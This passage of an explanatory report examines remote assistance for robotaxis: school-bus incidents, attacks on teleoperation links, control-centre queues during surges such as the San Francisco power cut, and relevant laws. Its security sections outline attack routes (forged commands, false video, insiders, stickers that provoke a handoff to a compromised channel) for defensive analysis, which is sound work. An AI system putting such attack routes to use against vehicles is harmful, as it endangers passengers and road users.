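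Waymos had also driven past school buses without bad advice from a remote worker. Waymo told NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that its cars sometimes stopped for a bus, then drove on because their software determined that they were blocking it or another priority vehicle. Waymo finished updating 3,067 vehicles on 17 November 2025, before the January incident. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after the fix, and the regulator is now reviewing whether it was adequate. The NTSB's account links only the 12 January incident to a remote worker's answer.

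Waymo's recall report also states that the sensors for avoiding people and collisions remained fully functional while its cars passed the buses. Even if they did, a child can step out from behind a bus too late for any sensor to help, so a veto that only checks for collisions isn't enough.

One improvement would be to require more confirmation for permissive answers than for cautious ones. "Yes, the signals are on" could take effect at once, while "No" would need confirmation from a second agent or from a visible change, such as the stop arm folding in. A stationary car can usually wait the extra seconds. If an agent wrongly answers "No" once in 200 cases, two independent agents would both be wrong once in 40,000. The benefit would be smaller if both agents saw the same unclear picture.

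The wording of the question matters too. Tandon and colleagues argue that designers must formalise remote guidance so that vehicles can interpret it unambiguously. In Austin, "No" could have meant that the vehicle wasn't a school bus or that its signals were off. Asking about each separately, with a "can't tell" option for both, would give the car clearer information.

### Experiments on a surgical robot

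Nothing in the NTSB's account suggests that the wrong answer was deliberate, but an attacker could send the same answer on purpose. Some of the most detailed early experiments on remote-control attacks involved the Raven II, a two-armed research robot that a surgeon operates over a network. In *To Make a Robot Secure*, Bonaci, Herron and colleagues (2015) recruited 20 engineering and computer science students to move rubber blocks between pegs with the robot, and interfered with the connection while the students worked.

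Even simple disruption was effective. When 55% or more of the individual commands went missing, the robot still worked but had trouble grasping blocks. At 90%, it was almost unusable. Added delays made the task take about five times as long on average. One participant took 33 seconds without a delay and 745 seconds with a delay that varied between 300 and 700 milliseconds.

The researchers also changed commands in transit, for example by swapping the movements of the two arms. Participants adapted within about 1.5 seconds, and one of the five who rated these attacks seems not to have noticed them. Random combinations of changes caused more serious errors, such as dropped blocks.

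In another attack, a single forged message let the attacker take control, and the robot followed the attacker's commands and ignored the operator's. The researchers could also trigger the robot's emergency stop by sending a command that its safety software flagged as too fast or out of bounds. They could prevent anyone from restarting the robot by doing this repeatedly.

The takeover worked because the robot accepted correctly formatted commands from any source. Bonaci and colleagues thought this was almost certainly an oversight by the developers. Encrypting the data used about 3 megabytes more memory and added no noticeable processor load.

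Robotaxi companies already encrypt and authenticate their connections, so the takeover is weak evidence that their cars could be taken over the same way. The emergency-stop attack is more relevant because, even with encryption, an attacker may be able to stop a car without forging a message, by altering a sign or jamming the link.

### Threats to a vehicle's remote link

Analysts have found many possible ways to attack a road vehicle's remote link. The Volpe Center's *Managing Cybersecurity for Automated Vehicles* (2026) describes a US government analysis of a hypothetical system in which remote staff mark waypoints for automated trucks. The analysis identified more than 90 threat scenarios and 24 possible countermeasures. The truck must still detect objects itself, so the system isn't designed for a truck that has cut off its perception.

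Much of the other work is also reviews and risk assessments, including *On Security Risk Management for Teleoperated Driving Systems* and *On The Road To Security Risk Management in Vehicle Teleoperation Scenarios* (2025), both from the University of Tartu. These help designers decide what to protect but don't measure how often an attack would succeed.

An impostor might log in with an operator's stolen credentials or pose as the control centre. The damage an impostor could do depends on what the real operator is allowed to do. Tesla's operators can move a car a short distance, change its destination, unlock its doors and reboot its systems. At a US Senate hearing in February 2026, Waymo's chief safety officer said of its cars, "You cannot actually hack into it, connect to it, and drive it remotely." SecureWorld's *Waymo Robotaxi 'Guidance' Operators Raise Security, Safety Concerns* (2026)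 points out that this leaves open whether someone could tamper with the guidance. Such tampering could set a car moving, since one wrong word of guidance was enough to do so in Austin.

An intruder who exploits one of the confirmed flaws in cars' telematics boxes might not need an operator's password at all.

An attacker could instead deceive a genuine operator with false video. Bonaci and colleagues expected this to be harder to carry out than changing commands, because the robot sends so much data, but also harder to detect. In their experiments, they changed the content of commands but not of the video.

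*Seeing is Not Believing* (2026) examines robot software that starts authenticating data only when a program publishes it, so an intruder can change an image before then. The suggested fix is a secure chip at the sensor that signs each image at capture and adds a number that always increases, to stop an intruder from forging images or reusing old ones.

The attack in that paper forged only one final image, because faking live video from several cameras at once would be impractical. This suggests that an operator should see several live views rather than a single photograph of a sign. Cryptographically signing images at the sensor wouldn't help against a sticker or a laser, because the camera would accurately record a misleading scene.

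Delaying a genuine command can be dangerous too. Suppose an operator sees an empty crossing and tells the car to go. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second takes 2.5 seconds to cross a 3.5-metre lane, so even a short delay could make the instruction unsafe. Encryption can't prevent such delays. *Data tamper detection*, from the European research project VALU3S, describes a test in which an attacker tries to delay data between a car and its remote station, but the expected result is only that the attacker can't read or change the driving commands.

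May Mobility says its system blocks expired commands. Zoox says its car wouldn't act on guidance based on outdated video if it conflicted with reality. Expiry times matter more after a car has isolated its perception, because the car may no longer notice that the scene has changed.

A malicious employee can pass every login check. Waymo makes it difficult for an agent to target a particular car, because its system assigns each request to an available agent with the right certification. About 70 agents are on duty at a time. If all of them could handle a request and the system chose at random, a malicious agent would have a 1 in 70 chance of receiving any given request. An accomplice would have to make the car send 49 requests to have a better than even chance of reaching that agent.

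Randomly assigning requests doesn't protect the fleet from an agent who is willing to harm any car, since that agent receives requests throughout the shift. Waymo, Tesla and others log what their staff do, which helps investigators afterwards and may deter some people but doesn't stop an agent's first harmful answer.

### Provoking a handoff

Waymo's agents advise a car only when it asks, and Tesla's operators can't connect to cars at will. These rules limit what an intruder in the remote system can do. If a car asks for help ten times a day, at random times, there is about a 7% chance that it will ask during the ten minutes an intruder has access.

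An altered sign that reliably sets off the car's attack detector could make it almost certain that the car will isolate its classifier and request remote help. The attacker might then send a false answer, or show false video to the real operator. The car would then depend on the channel that the attacker controls, and isolating the classifier would have removed some of the information the car could use to reject the answer.

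An attacker may be able to exploit the remote channel by overloading the operator, without breaking into the system. *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles* (2025) describes how an attacker could manipulate a vehicle's surroundings so that its AI agents ask the user too many questions. The user starts to give rushed or inconsistent answers, which the system treats as reliable. The resulting plan can still pass later safety checks because it looks normal. The paper is about the vehicle's user, but a remote operator could make the same mistakes.

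Existing defences often don't deal with this sequence. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that most work on intrusions separates detection from vehicle control, offers only a few fixed responses, or has no good plan for involving a human.

A sensible precaution would be to give remote staff less power over the car after an alarm. They could still tell it to stop or stay where it is, but they could move it only at very low speed, with an independent obstacle check and confirmation from a second person, ideally at another site. This would slow recovery after a false alarm, and most alarms will probably be false. But without such limits, anyone who could trigger the alarm with a sticker could put the car into its least protected mode.

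### Testing whether a car refuses bad commands

Zoox has tested its veto by simulating attacks on it. *Scenario Fuzzer*, by Hu, de Nicola and colleagues, describes a tool that generates harmful remote commands and searches for those that best expose weaknesses in the vehicle's controller. The Zoox team's slides for the 2025 Black Hat security conference show the kind of exchange an attacker could exploit. The car sends a query about whether something is blocking its way, and the operator replies that the lane has shifted or closed, then suggests waypoints or a stop.

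*Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle Resilience*, Conference Intel's summary of the talk, reports that the team ran more than 50,000 variations of driving scenarios and found collisions caused by a bug in the prediction software. If so, a reliable veto requires the car to predict other road users' movements correctly as well as detect them. Finding such a bug shows why these simulations are worth running and why a company's description of its veto shouldn't be taken as proof that it works.

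A useful next test would be to remove objects from the car's perception output, as Bansal and colleagues did when they tested Perception Simplex, and then send the same harmful commands. The results would show how well the veto still works when perception is under attack.

Researchers at Purdue and the University of Michigan have developed a separate safety check for remotely operated cars. According to Tech Briefs' *The New Safety Net for Human-Assisted AVs*, it detects dangerous manoeuvres and overrides them before a crash. The researchers also use sensors on nearby vehicles and roadside equipment to give a wider view. Those sensors could reveal an obstacle that an attacker has hidden from the car's own camera, but the car would need a way to check that their data was genuine.

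### What each defence leaves open

| Defence | Helps against | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual authentication and encryption | Outsiders who pose as the car or control centre, or change messages | Infected computers at either end, insiders, delayed messages and blocked links |
| Hardware keys for staff | Stolen passwords | Insiders, and intruders who take over a computer after login |
| Speed and standstill limits | High-speed crashes under remote control | Slow collisions, dangerous stopping places and commands that don't involve remote driving |
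| Continuous operator authentication | An impostor who takes over during a session | Insiders, recorded movements and one-word answers |
| Independent obstacle check | Commands to drive into an obstacle | Signs, traffic lights and some moving traffic |
| No remote driving | Direct remote control of steering and brakes | Wrong advice, malicious software updates and cars that cannot move without help |

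Waymo and May Mobility use mutual authentication, in which the car and the control centre each prove their identity to the other. Waymo and Tesla also require staff to log in with a hardware-based method, so a stolen password alone won't give access. These defences are cheap and effective against outsiders, and any remote system should have them. They verify which computer or account sent a command, but not whether the command is safe.

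Tesla requires remote driving to start from a standstill and stay at or below 10 mph (16 km/h), which reduces the force of a crash. A car at 10 mph has about a tenth of the kinetic energy it has at 50 km/h, but it can still injure a pedestrian or stop on a railway crossing. The limit also applies only to direct control, so if an impostor changed the car's destination, the car could drive there at normal speed.

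Continuous operator authentication means checking throughout a session whether the same person is still in control. In *Continuous Operator Authentication for Teleoperated Systems Using Hidden Markov Models*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2020) built a system that learns how each operator typically moves. It compares the last few seconds of movement with statistical models of the known operators and picks the closest match.

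Ten people tested the system by moving a virtual ring over pegs. It identified the right person about 70% of the time from one second of movement, and about 80% from five seconds. On recordings from a real surgical robot, accuracy was higher, at 81% to 95%. Each simulated attack joined the first half of one person's recording to the second half of another's. The system took an average of 0.49 seconds to detect the change using one-second samples, and 2.35 seconds using five-second samples. A car at 50 km/h travels 7 metres in 0.49 seconds and 33 metres in 2.35 seconds.

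These error rates are too high for a system that stops the car whenever it suspects an impostor. With one-second samples, the method would pick the wrong person as the best match about three times in ten. A mismatch might justify asking the operator to log in again while the car is stationary. Yan and colleagues acknowledge that tiredness can change how people move, and that an attacker might replay recorded movements. Their method also can't identify an agent who only clicks "No".

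The strongest protection against remote hijacking is to have no remote driving, which is the design Interiano describes for Aurora's trucks. But this rules out the last part of Almutairi and Barnawi's proposal. If a car has isolated its perception and has no adequate backup, someone has to go and get it. Motional already sends field staff when it can't resolve a problem remotely.

Even a car that can't be driven remotely usually accepts software updates. In less than two weeks, Waymo updated the software on 3,067 vehicles to change how they behaved around school buses. Anyone who could send a false update might remove the veto or add remote control. Almutairi and Barnawi's second measure, updating the system over 5G, would rely on this kind of access when the car may already be under attack.

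Cars can accept only updates that have the manufacturer's digital signature, and install them only when parked. Someone inside the company could still sign a malicious update, or an intruder could steal the signing key. A manufacturer could put the most important limits in hardware that updates cannot change, but it would have to recall the cars to a workshop if one of those limits turned out to be wrong.

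## Many vehicles asking for help at once

A control centre has far fewer agents than cars to help, so whether a car gets help in time also depends on how many other cars are requesting it.

### Why alarms can come together

Suppose 3,000 cars are on the road and each gives one false alarm per thousand hours, as in an earlier example. The fleet produces about three false alarms an hour. If the alarms are independent, the chance of ten or more in a given ten-minute period is about one in six billion, so a small team could easily handle them.

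The cars in a fleet run the same software, so a sticker that fools one car's classifier will probably fool the next car that passes it. A monitor that overreacts to low sun will do so in every car driving west that evening. The cars also depend on the same control centre and often on the same mobile network, so a fault in either can leave many requests for help unanswered.

Waymo recalled more than 4,400 cars in November 2026 because of a shared fault. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that the company's cars had driven into closed freeway lanes at least eight times in about five weeks, and that three more did so a few days after a software change. Thousands of cars had the fault, but it showed up only about a dozen times because a car first had to come across a closed lane. A shared fault causes a burst of alarms only if many cars encounter the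 trigger at about the same time.

One altered sign would therefore be a poor way to overload a control centre. If ten robotaxis pass it each hour, they send ten requests an hour. That is more than three times the number of false alarms from the whole fleet, but still few for dozens of agents. The main danger is that several cars might stop at the same junction. False map data, a bad software update or an event unrelated to an attack could affect far more cars at once.

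### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers stop and take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car may also ask a remote agent to confirm that it should go. The company introduced these checks as a precaution early on, when it had fewer cars.

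The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. At a March 2026 city hearing covered by The Voice of San Francisco, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the cars had managed the early stages without many problems. By evening they were meeting more dark signals and sending more requests. Answers took longer than usual, and some cars waited at intersections for them, which made the traffic jams worse. Fortune (2025) describes cars that stopped in the middle of an intersection, forcing other drivers to swerve around them.

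Waymo's data shows 1,593 stoppages of at least two minutes in the affected area, according to ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*. Just over 800 of its cars entered the area, so each stopped about twice on average. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, seems to have counted stoppages as cars when it wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled. The data doesn't show how many of these cars were waiting for an agent and how many were stuck in traffic.

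In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. SFCTA reports that at least three cars got in the way of emergency services, delaying an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocking firefighters on their way to two fires, including the substation fire. City staff called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one caller spent 53 minutes on hold. The mayor then phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to leave the roads, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

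The average number of requests seems too low to explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed a two-minute check, spread evenly between noon and 11 p.m., agents would have received about 640 requests an hour. Waymo's 70 or so agents could have answered 2,100 an hour. Waymo describes a concentrated spike in requests, which may explain most of the backlog. The checks may also have taken longer than two minutes, or only some agents may have had the right training. The company has not published enough detail to tell, and more staff would solve some of these problems better than others.

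The power cut shows that one event can cause more requests than a control centre can handle, even when each request is fairly simple. It was not an attack, and nothing suggests that the cars' perception failed, so it provides no estimate of how often cars under attack would ask for help. An attack on the same number of cars could well cause longer delays, because an agent may need more time to recognise a manipulated scene than a dark traffic light.

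Waymo responded by updating its software to give its cars information about regional power cuts, so that they cross dark junctions more decisively. It also gave its hotline staff more training and set up a process for handling the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, it declined to say what its ratio of remote staff to cars was or when it would have more capacity.

Fixing how a fleet handles dark traffic signals doesn't prepare it for every kind of surge. On 4 July 2026, more than 100,000 people gathered on San Francisco's waterfront for fireworks. Entrepreneur's *Waymo Has Nearly 4,000 Cars on the Road* reports that Waymos blocked intersections as the crowd left, and some people were stuck behind them for over three hours. The article does not mention whether the cars were waiting for remote help.

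### The stoppage in Wuhan

On the evening of 31 March 2026, more than 100 of Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxis stopped on roads in Wuhan, China. Some stopped in the middle lane of an elevated ring road, with traffic passing on both sides, and their passengers were afraid to get out. The Los Angeles Times' *Passengers stranded in moving traffic after robotaxi outage in China's Wuhan* (2026) describes one passenger whose screen showed a message that staff would arrive in five minutes, but nobody came. According to Tech Brew's *The day the robotaxis froze* (2026), there were some collisions but no reported injuries.

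Police blamed a "system malfunction" without saying what had gone wrong, and two unofficial explanations conflict. 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), a Chinese commentary, says the cars stopped where they were because they had lost contact with Baidu's cloud platform. Carscoops cites an unnamed source who said Baidu's engineers had sent the cars a command to stop and collect data.

A customer service agent told one passenger that there was a network fault, which fits the first explanation slightly better. FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026) reported this in September and said that Baidu had resumed service in parts of the city but still hadn't published the cause. The government hadn't disclosed the cause by July either, according to The Straits Times' *China resumes issuing robotaxi licences after long freeze* (2026).

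If the first explanation is right, a lost connection stopped cars whose perception was working. If the second is right, the control centre caused the stoppage. The Wuhan stoppage is good evidence that a large part of a fleet can stop at once, but it is weak evidence about the cause until Baidu or the authorities publish their findings.

### How long the queue gets

Waymo told Senator Markey in a February 2026 letter that it had about 70 agents on duty for a fleet of over 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars. This can be enough on an ordinary day because few cars need help at the same time.

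Suppose 300 cars raise an alarm together and each needs an agent for two minutes. Agents can't share a car, so 70 agents can help 70 cars every two minutes. They finish the first 280 cars after eight minutes and the last 20 after ten. The average car waits 3 minutes and 20 seconds before an agent starts on it.

This assumes that every agent is free and certified for the request. If only 35 of the 70 are, clearing the queue takes 18 minutes. If all 70 are available but each car needs five minutes, it takes 25 minutes.

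For requests that keep arriving, engineers often use the Erlang C formula, which comes from early work on telephone exchanges. Let *n* be the number of agents, *s* the average time an agent spends on a request, and *λ* the number of requests per minute. Then *a* = *λs* is the average number of busy agents, and *ρ* = *a*/*n* is the share of capacity in use. The average wait is

*W* = *Cs*/(*n*(1 − *ρ*)),

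where *C* is the probability that a new request finds every agent busy:

*C* = (*a*ⁿ/*n*!) / (*a*ⁿ/*n*! + (1 − *ρ*) Σ *a*ᵏ/*k*!), with the sum running from *k* = 0 to *n* − 1.

As *ρ* approaches 1, the denominator of the first formula approaches zero and the wait becomes very long. The table is for 70 agents who spend an average of two minutes on each request.

| Capacity in use | Requests per hour | Chance of having to wait | Average wait |
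|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1,680 | 5% | 0.4 s |
| 90% | 1,890 | 29% | 5 s |
| 95% | 1,995 | 57% | 20 s |
| 98% | 2,058 | 81% | 69 s |
| 99% | 2,079 | 90% | 155 s |

Raising the load from 95% to 99% of capacity adds only 84 requests an hour but makes the average wait almost eight times as long. Above 100%, the queue keeps growing. At 2,400 requests an hour, it would grow by 300 cars every hour.

Small teams keep cars waiting much longer than large ones at the same workload per agent. Seven agents working at 90% of capacity would keep a car waiting for about two minutes on average, compared with five seconds for 70 agents. Dividing agents by city or certification can therefore cause long waits even if there seem to be enough agents in total.

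The formula assumes that requests arrive independently, so it underestimates the wait when alarms come in bursts. It also assumes that every car waits until an agent answers, but in practice many cars resolve the problem without help first, which shortens the queue. A stalled car can lengthen the queue by blocking other cars, which then ask for help too.

### Ways to shorten the queue

The most obvious remedy is more staff. To help all 300 cars immediately, Waymo would need 300 available agents, more than four times the number it has on duty, and most would have nothing to do on a normal day. On-call staff would be cheaper but take time to start work. In a Reuters report carried by Cyprus Mail after the power cut, Missy Cummings, a former adviser to the US road safety regulator, argued that companies need backup remote operations for catastrophic failures.

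Zoox also monitors how busy its staff are and can reduce demand by making fewer robotaxis available, call in more staff or move requests to another centre. Taking cars out of service early prevents some later requests but doesn't help cars that have already stopped.

Spreading agents across several centres protects against a failure at one of them. Waymo has four centres, in Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines, and automatically reassigns work if one fails. If each had a quarter of the agents, losing one would leave about 52, who would need 12 minutes instead of 10 to help the 300 cars. The centres could still fail together if they depend on the same software or login system.

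Triage, which means helping the most urgent cases first, can greatly reduce the danger, though it doesn't shorten the queue. If 20 of the 300 cars are on railway tracks or in the way of an ambulance, the agents can help all 20 in the first round, compared with only about five if they took the cars in random order. But a car that has isolated its perception may not know that it's blocking an ambulance. The control centre would have to learn this from the emergency services, so it needs someone to answer the hotline.

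Cars can also learn to ask for help less often. Motional told Markey that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 but about 6% now. These are shares, so they don't show how far the total fell, but they suggest that a company can largely eliminate a common type of request. An attacker would probably create a situation that the cars haven't learned to handle. Making cars more decisive is also risky, because they may ask less often even when they are wrong.

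Resolving the problem on board would help most. If 90% of the 300 cars could do so, only 30 would need an agent and none would have to wait. A car that doubts only one sign can treat it as a stop sign, but one that has cut off its whole perception network may need a field crew to move it. At half an hour per car, 20 crews would take seven and a half hours to move 300 cars. One idea discussed at the San Francisco hearing was that Waymo could get extra help for stalled cars by working with companies such as DoorDash, a delivery service.

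### One command for the whole fleet

When many cars have the same problem, one answer may be enough for all of them. If 30 cars report the same altered sign, an agent could identify it once and the control centre could send the answer to every car nearby. Waymo's power-cut update similarly gives the whole fleet information that each car would otherwise have to request.

The drawback is that a mistake also reaches every car. When the agent in Austin wrongly answered "No" about the school bus, the answer went to only one Waymo. If a control centre told the whole fleet that a real stop sign was not valid, every car that trusted the message might ignore the sign, even if no attacker had put a sticker on it.

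Central commands can already move many cars at once. During the power cut, Waymo directed its fleet to pull over and park, then brought the cars back to their depots in waves. This was sensible, and the cars could look for suitable places to stop. But an engineer could mistakenly send a similar command at the wrong time, or an intruder in the control centre could do so. A command to stop immediately might leave cars blocking lanes across a city. Even if only one stop in 1,000 caused a crash, stopping 3,000 cars would cause three crashes on average.

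The onboard veto may not prevent this, because it checks for dangerous movement and stopping usually seems cautious. A false command to isolate every classifier would also look like a safety measure, and it could cause more simultaneous requests than the control centre can handle.

A company can limit the damage by sending a new command to a few cars first. If the command makes one car in ten behave dangerously, a trial with 30 cars has a 96% chance of revealing the problem. If the command affects only one car in 100, that chance falls to 26%, and the trial needs about 300 cars to have a 95% chance. A trial also takes time, which is a problem when a mayor wants the streets cleared immediately.

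The rules could therefore depend on the command. Changes to how cars interpret signs, or to which systems they trust, could go out in stages and require approval from two people. An urgent order to pull over could go out at once, but only to cars in the affected area, and each car could keep driving until it found a safe place to stop.

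## What laws and standards require

Vehicle law usually sets a result, such as a safe stop, and leaves the manufacturer to decide how to achieve it. A company that sends out fleet commands in stages therefore does so largely by choice. None of the main rules on automated driving seems to require a vehicle to isolate a classifier under attack or to defer to a remote authority. The closest is a German provision that requires a driverless vehicle to bring itself to a minimal risk condition if its radio link fails or if someone gains unauthorised access to that link.

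| Rule | Subject | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Cybersecurity | In force; compulsory for new cars, vans, lorries and buses in the EU since July 2024 |
| UN Regulation 157 | Level 3 lane keeping | In force since 2021 |
| Draft UN Regulation 185 | Automated driving systems | Awaiting final adoption |
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | Fully automated vehicles | In force |
| German Road Traffic Act | Driverless vehicles in approved areas | In force since 2021 |
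| German remote driving ordinance | Remote driving | In force since December 2025, as a five-year trial |
| Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Self-driving vehicles in Britain | Passed; the government planned full implementation for late 2027 |
| BSI Flex 1886 | Remote operation | Voluntary British guidance |
| GB 44495-2024 | Vehicle cybersecurity in China | In force |
| GB 44721-2026 | Level 3 and 4 systems in China | Published; binding on new vehicle types from July 2027 |

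The UN's vehicle forum adopted its rules for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). One of the two parallel texts, Regulation 185, belongs to a 1958 agreement under which countries recognise each other's vehicle approvals. In a notice of 30 July, the United Nations (2026) gave those countries six months to object. The regulation takes effect at the end of January 2027 unless more than a fifth of them object.

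The other text is a global technical regulation, which falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States. NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) explains that each country should then start adding some or all of such a regulation to its own rules, but may decline in writing.

Both texts rely more on safety management, a safety case and monitoring after sale than on pass/fail tests, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). A manufacturer could therefore isolate the classifier, add a second one or do something else, if it convinces the authority that the vehicle is safe enough.

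### Detecting and responding to attacks

UN Regulation 155 requires a manufacturer to have a management system for finding and handling cyber risks throughout a vehicle's life. It also requires each vehicle type to have measures to detect and prevent attacks, and to keep data for investigating them. The regulation does not prescribe what the vehicle should do in the seconds after it detects an attack.

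It is also unclear whether an altered stop sign counts as a cyberattack. The regulation defines cybersecurity as protection from threats to electrical or electronic components. A sticker on a sign touches no component of the car, so a manufacturer could argue that the regulation does not apply. An approval authority could reply that the definition also protects the vehicle's functions, and that altering the sign is an attack on one of them. A forged message on the vehicle's internal network is much more clearly a cyberattack.

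Under guidance that GlobalAutoRegs summarises, the authority handling an application shares its cybersecurity information with other authorities at least 14 days before the first approval, so they can comment and compare judgements.

China's GB 44495-2024 covers external connections, communications, software updates and data, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. These categories fit attacks that break into the vehicle's systems better than attacks that fool the perception network with a sticker. In November 2026, a Chinese standards committee published six draft guides on AI in vehicles, including one on the security of the AI and another on testing end-to-end driving systems. These could deal more directly with attacks on neural networks, but they would not be mandatory even if finalized.

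California's 2018 deployment rules require manufacturers to certify that their vehicles meet current industry standards for defending against, detecting and responding to cyberattacks and false control commands. The rules let each manufacturer choose how its vehicles respond.

The rules on software updates complicate Almutairi and Barnawi's suggestion to update the system over 5G. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary of a document on AI in vehicle safety systems, retraining a network creates a new version of the system, which developers must validate and assess again, then install through a controlled update under UN Regulation 156. A manufacturer therefore couldn't properly retrain a classifier and send it to a car during an attack. Sending a correction for one sign would be different, because it leaves the network unchanged.

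### Where safety and security analyses meet

Engineers divide dangers by cause. ISO 26262 covers malfunctions, such as a broken camera. ISO 21448 covers foreseeable misuse and systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that can't read a sign in low sun. It requires developers to identify the situations that could make a system dangerous, improve the design, and test for dangerous situations they have not thought of. ISO 21448 excludes cybersecurity threats.

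Those threats belong to ISO/SAE 21434, which China has adopted unchanged as a recommended standard. It asks developers to:

1. list what needs protection, such as the camera images;
2. identify what an attacker could do and how much harm would follow;
3. work out the possible routes of attack and rate how feasible each one is;
4. combine harm and feasibility into a risk rating, then decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or accept the risk.

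A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers AI in road vehicles. To follow it, developers must set safety requirements for the AI component, manage its training and test data, investigate what could cause wrong outputs, and monitor the component in use. They must also combine the evidence into an argument that the component is safe enough. The document is a publicly available specification, which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard.

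All of these analyses can miss a stop sign altered with stickers. Nothing in the car is broken, so the team working on malfunctions may ignore it. The ISO 21448 team may leave it to the security team because somebody altered the sign to fool the car, while the security team may be looking only for ways into the car's electronics. If a teenager put the same stickers on the sign with no thought of self-driving cars, it would be an ordinary perception problem under ISO 21448. The car receives the same image in both cases and should respond the same way.

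ISO 26262 requires safety and cybersecurity staff to communicate, and ISO/SAE 21434 bases its ratings of physical harm on the severity scale in ISO 26262. If the safety team finds that a missed stop sign could kill someone, the security team can use the same severity rating. The security team can then tell the safety team which attacks the backup has to survive.

Probabilities make the safety and security analyses harder to combine, because a safety team may treat failures as independent when an attacker could cause them together. The safety and security teams may also want opposite responses to a suspected intrusion, since closing the car's connections keeps the intruder out but also cuts off the remote operator.

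### Reaching a minimal risk condition

China's GB 44721-2026 requires a level 3 car to perform a minimal risk manoeuvre if the driver fails to take over. GlobalAutoRegs reports that the car must be able to change lanes and should aim to stop at the roadside without blocking traffic. It may stop in its lane if a severe failure makes the roadside unsafe. A level 4 car must stop in a safe area, at the roadside or in its lane, depending on how severe the failure is.

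A car that has isolated its whole perception network would probably have to rely on the exception for severe failures. Stopping in a traffic lane would be harder to justify if the car had lost only its sign classifier.

The Chinese standard seems to limit reliance on remote control. The June 2026 draft required level 4 systems to manage risks without depending on remote assistance for the driving itself, according to the Internet Info Agency (2026). TechNode reports that the final text also covers remote assistance. If it keeps the draft's requirement, a car could still receive advice from a control centre, but its safety case couldn't depend on a remote operator driving it to safety.

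A recommended Chinese standard on "design operating conditions" includes the vehicle's own state as well as the road and weather. A draft revision of China's Road Traffic Safety Law would require manufacturers to prevent anyone from activating automated driving outside those conditions. If those conditions include a working classifier, a car that has stopped with its classifier isolated couldn't start driving itself again until someone had dealt with the problem.

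Germany's Road Traffic Act requires a driverless vehicle to detect when it has reached its limits. When it does, or when it has a technical fault, it must enter a minimal risk condition by stopping in the safest place it can and switching on its hazard lights. This covers an attack that the vehicle detects, but a classifier that gives a wrong output with high confidence provides no sign that the vehicle has reached a limit.

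The UN texts use the term "mitigated risk condition". In April 2026, SAE pointed out that the draft reporting rules did not require manufacturers to report a stop in an unsafe place or define such a place (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS*, 2026). Under that wording, a manufacturer might not have to report a car that stopped just beyond a blind bend if nobody hit it. Regulators would then struggle to learn how often a legally successful stop leaves a car in danger.

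EU rules for automated valet parking are stricter about when to stop. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) requires a direct transition to a minimal risk condition after recognised misuse or damage. An immediate stop is easier to justify here because the car is in a parking area and its maximum speed is 30 km/h. The regulation also removes the limit of 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year for valet parking, but the limit still applies to other fully automated vehicles.

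### Handing over to a person

Under UN Regulation 157, if the driver doesn't respond to a takeover request, the car may start a minimal risk manoeuvre no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It has to keep driving in the meantime. At the regulation's top speed of 130 km/h, it travels 361 metres in those 10 seconds, and stopping at the normal maximum braking rate of 4 m/s² takes another 163 metres.

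Ten seconds is much longer than drivers take on average to touch the controls, but it may be too short for them to understand their surroundings fully. The rule also depends on the car being able to drive safely during the wait. After a severe failure, the car is allowed to start the manoeuvre immediately. It is less clear whether fooling the network without damaging it counts as such a failure.

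The regulation covers only roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and physically separate opposing traffic, so it offers little guidance for stop signs at junctions. According to the Council of the EU, it was among the regulations that the UN forum might amend in June 2026.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act requires that the person in the car have enough time to take control and that the vehicle respond safely if they don't, but it doesn't specify how many seconds they must have. If nobody on board has that role, a licensed operator, the nearest British equivalent of a central authority, is responsible for detecting and responding to problems during the journey. The Act doesn't require the operator to drive the vehicle remotely or to have the final say over each manoeuvre.

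German law is more explicit about whether the vehicle or its human supervisor prevails. The supervisor, called the technical supervisor, can approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and can deactivate the vehicle at any time. But the vehicle must check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies, and if the manoeuvre would endanger someone, the vehicle must refuse it and enter a minimal risk condition. This is close to the onboard veto that most robotaxi companies promise, and both depend on the vehicle's perception.

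Proposed UN guidance treats remote help as an option. For example, if a police officer tells a car to move out of the way, the manufacturer may rely on remote intervention or let the officer drive (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

### Losing the remote link

The German rule on radio links requires a stable connection that is protected against unauthorised access. If the connection breaks or somebody gains such access, the vehicle must enter a minimal risk condition. The Act does not specify how many seconds must pass before a connection counts as broken, so it leaves open how long the vehicle should wait before it stops.

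The rule sensibly requires the vehicle to safely handle the loss of its link, but this means a jammer can stop a vehicle by blocking the link, since the vehicle must then stop to comply. An attack on the perception network wouldn't trigger this provision unless the attacker also interfered with the link.

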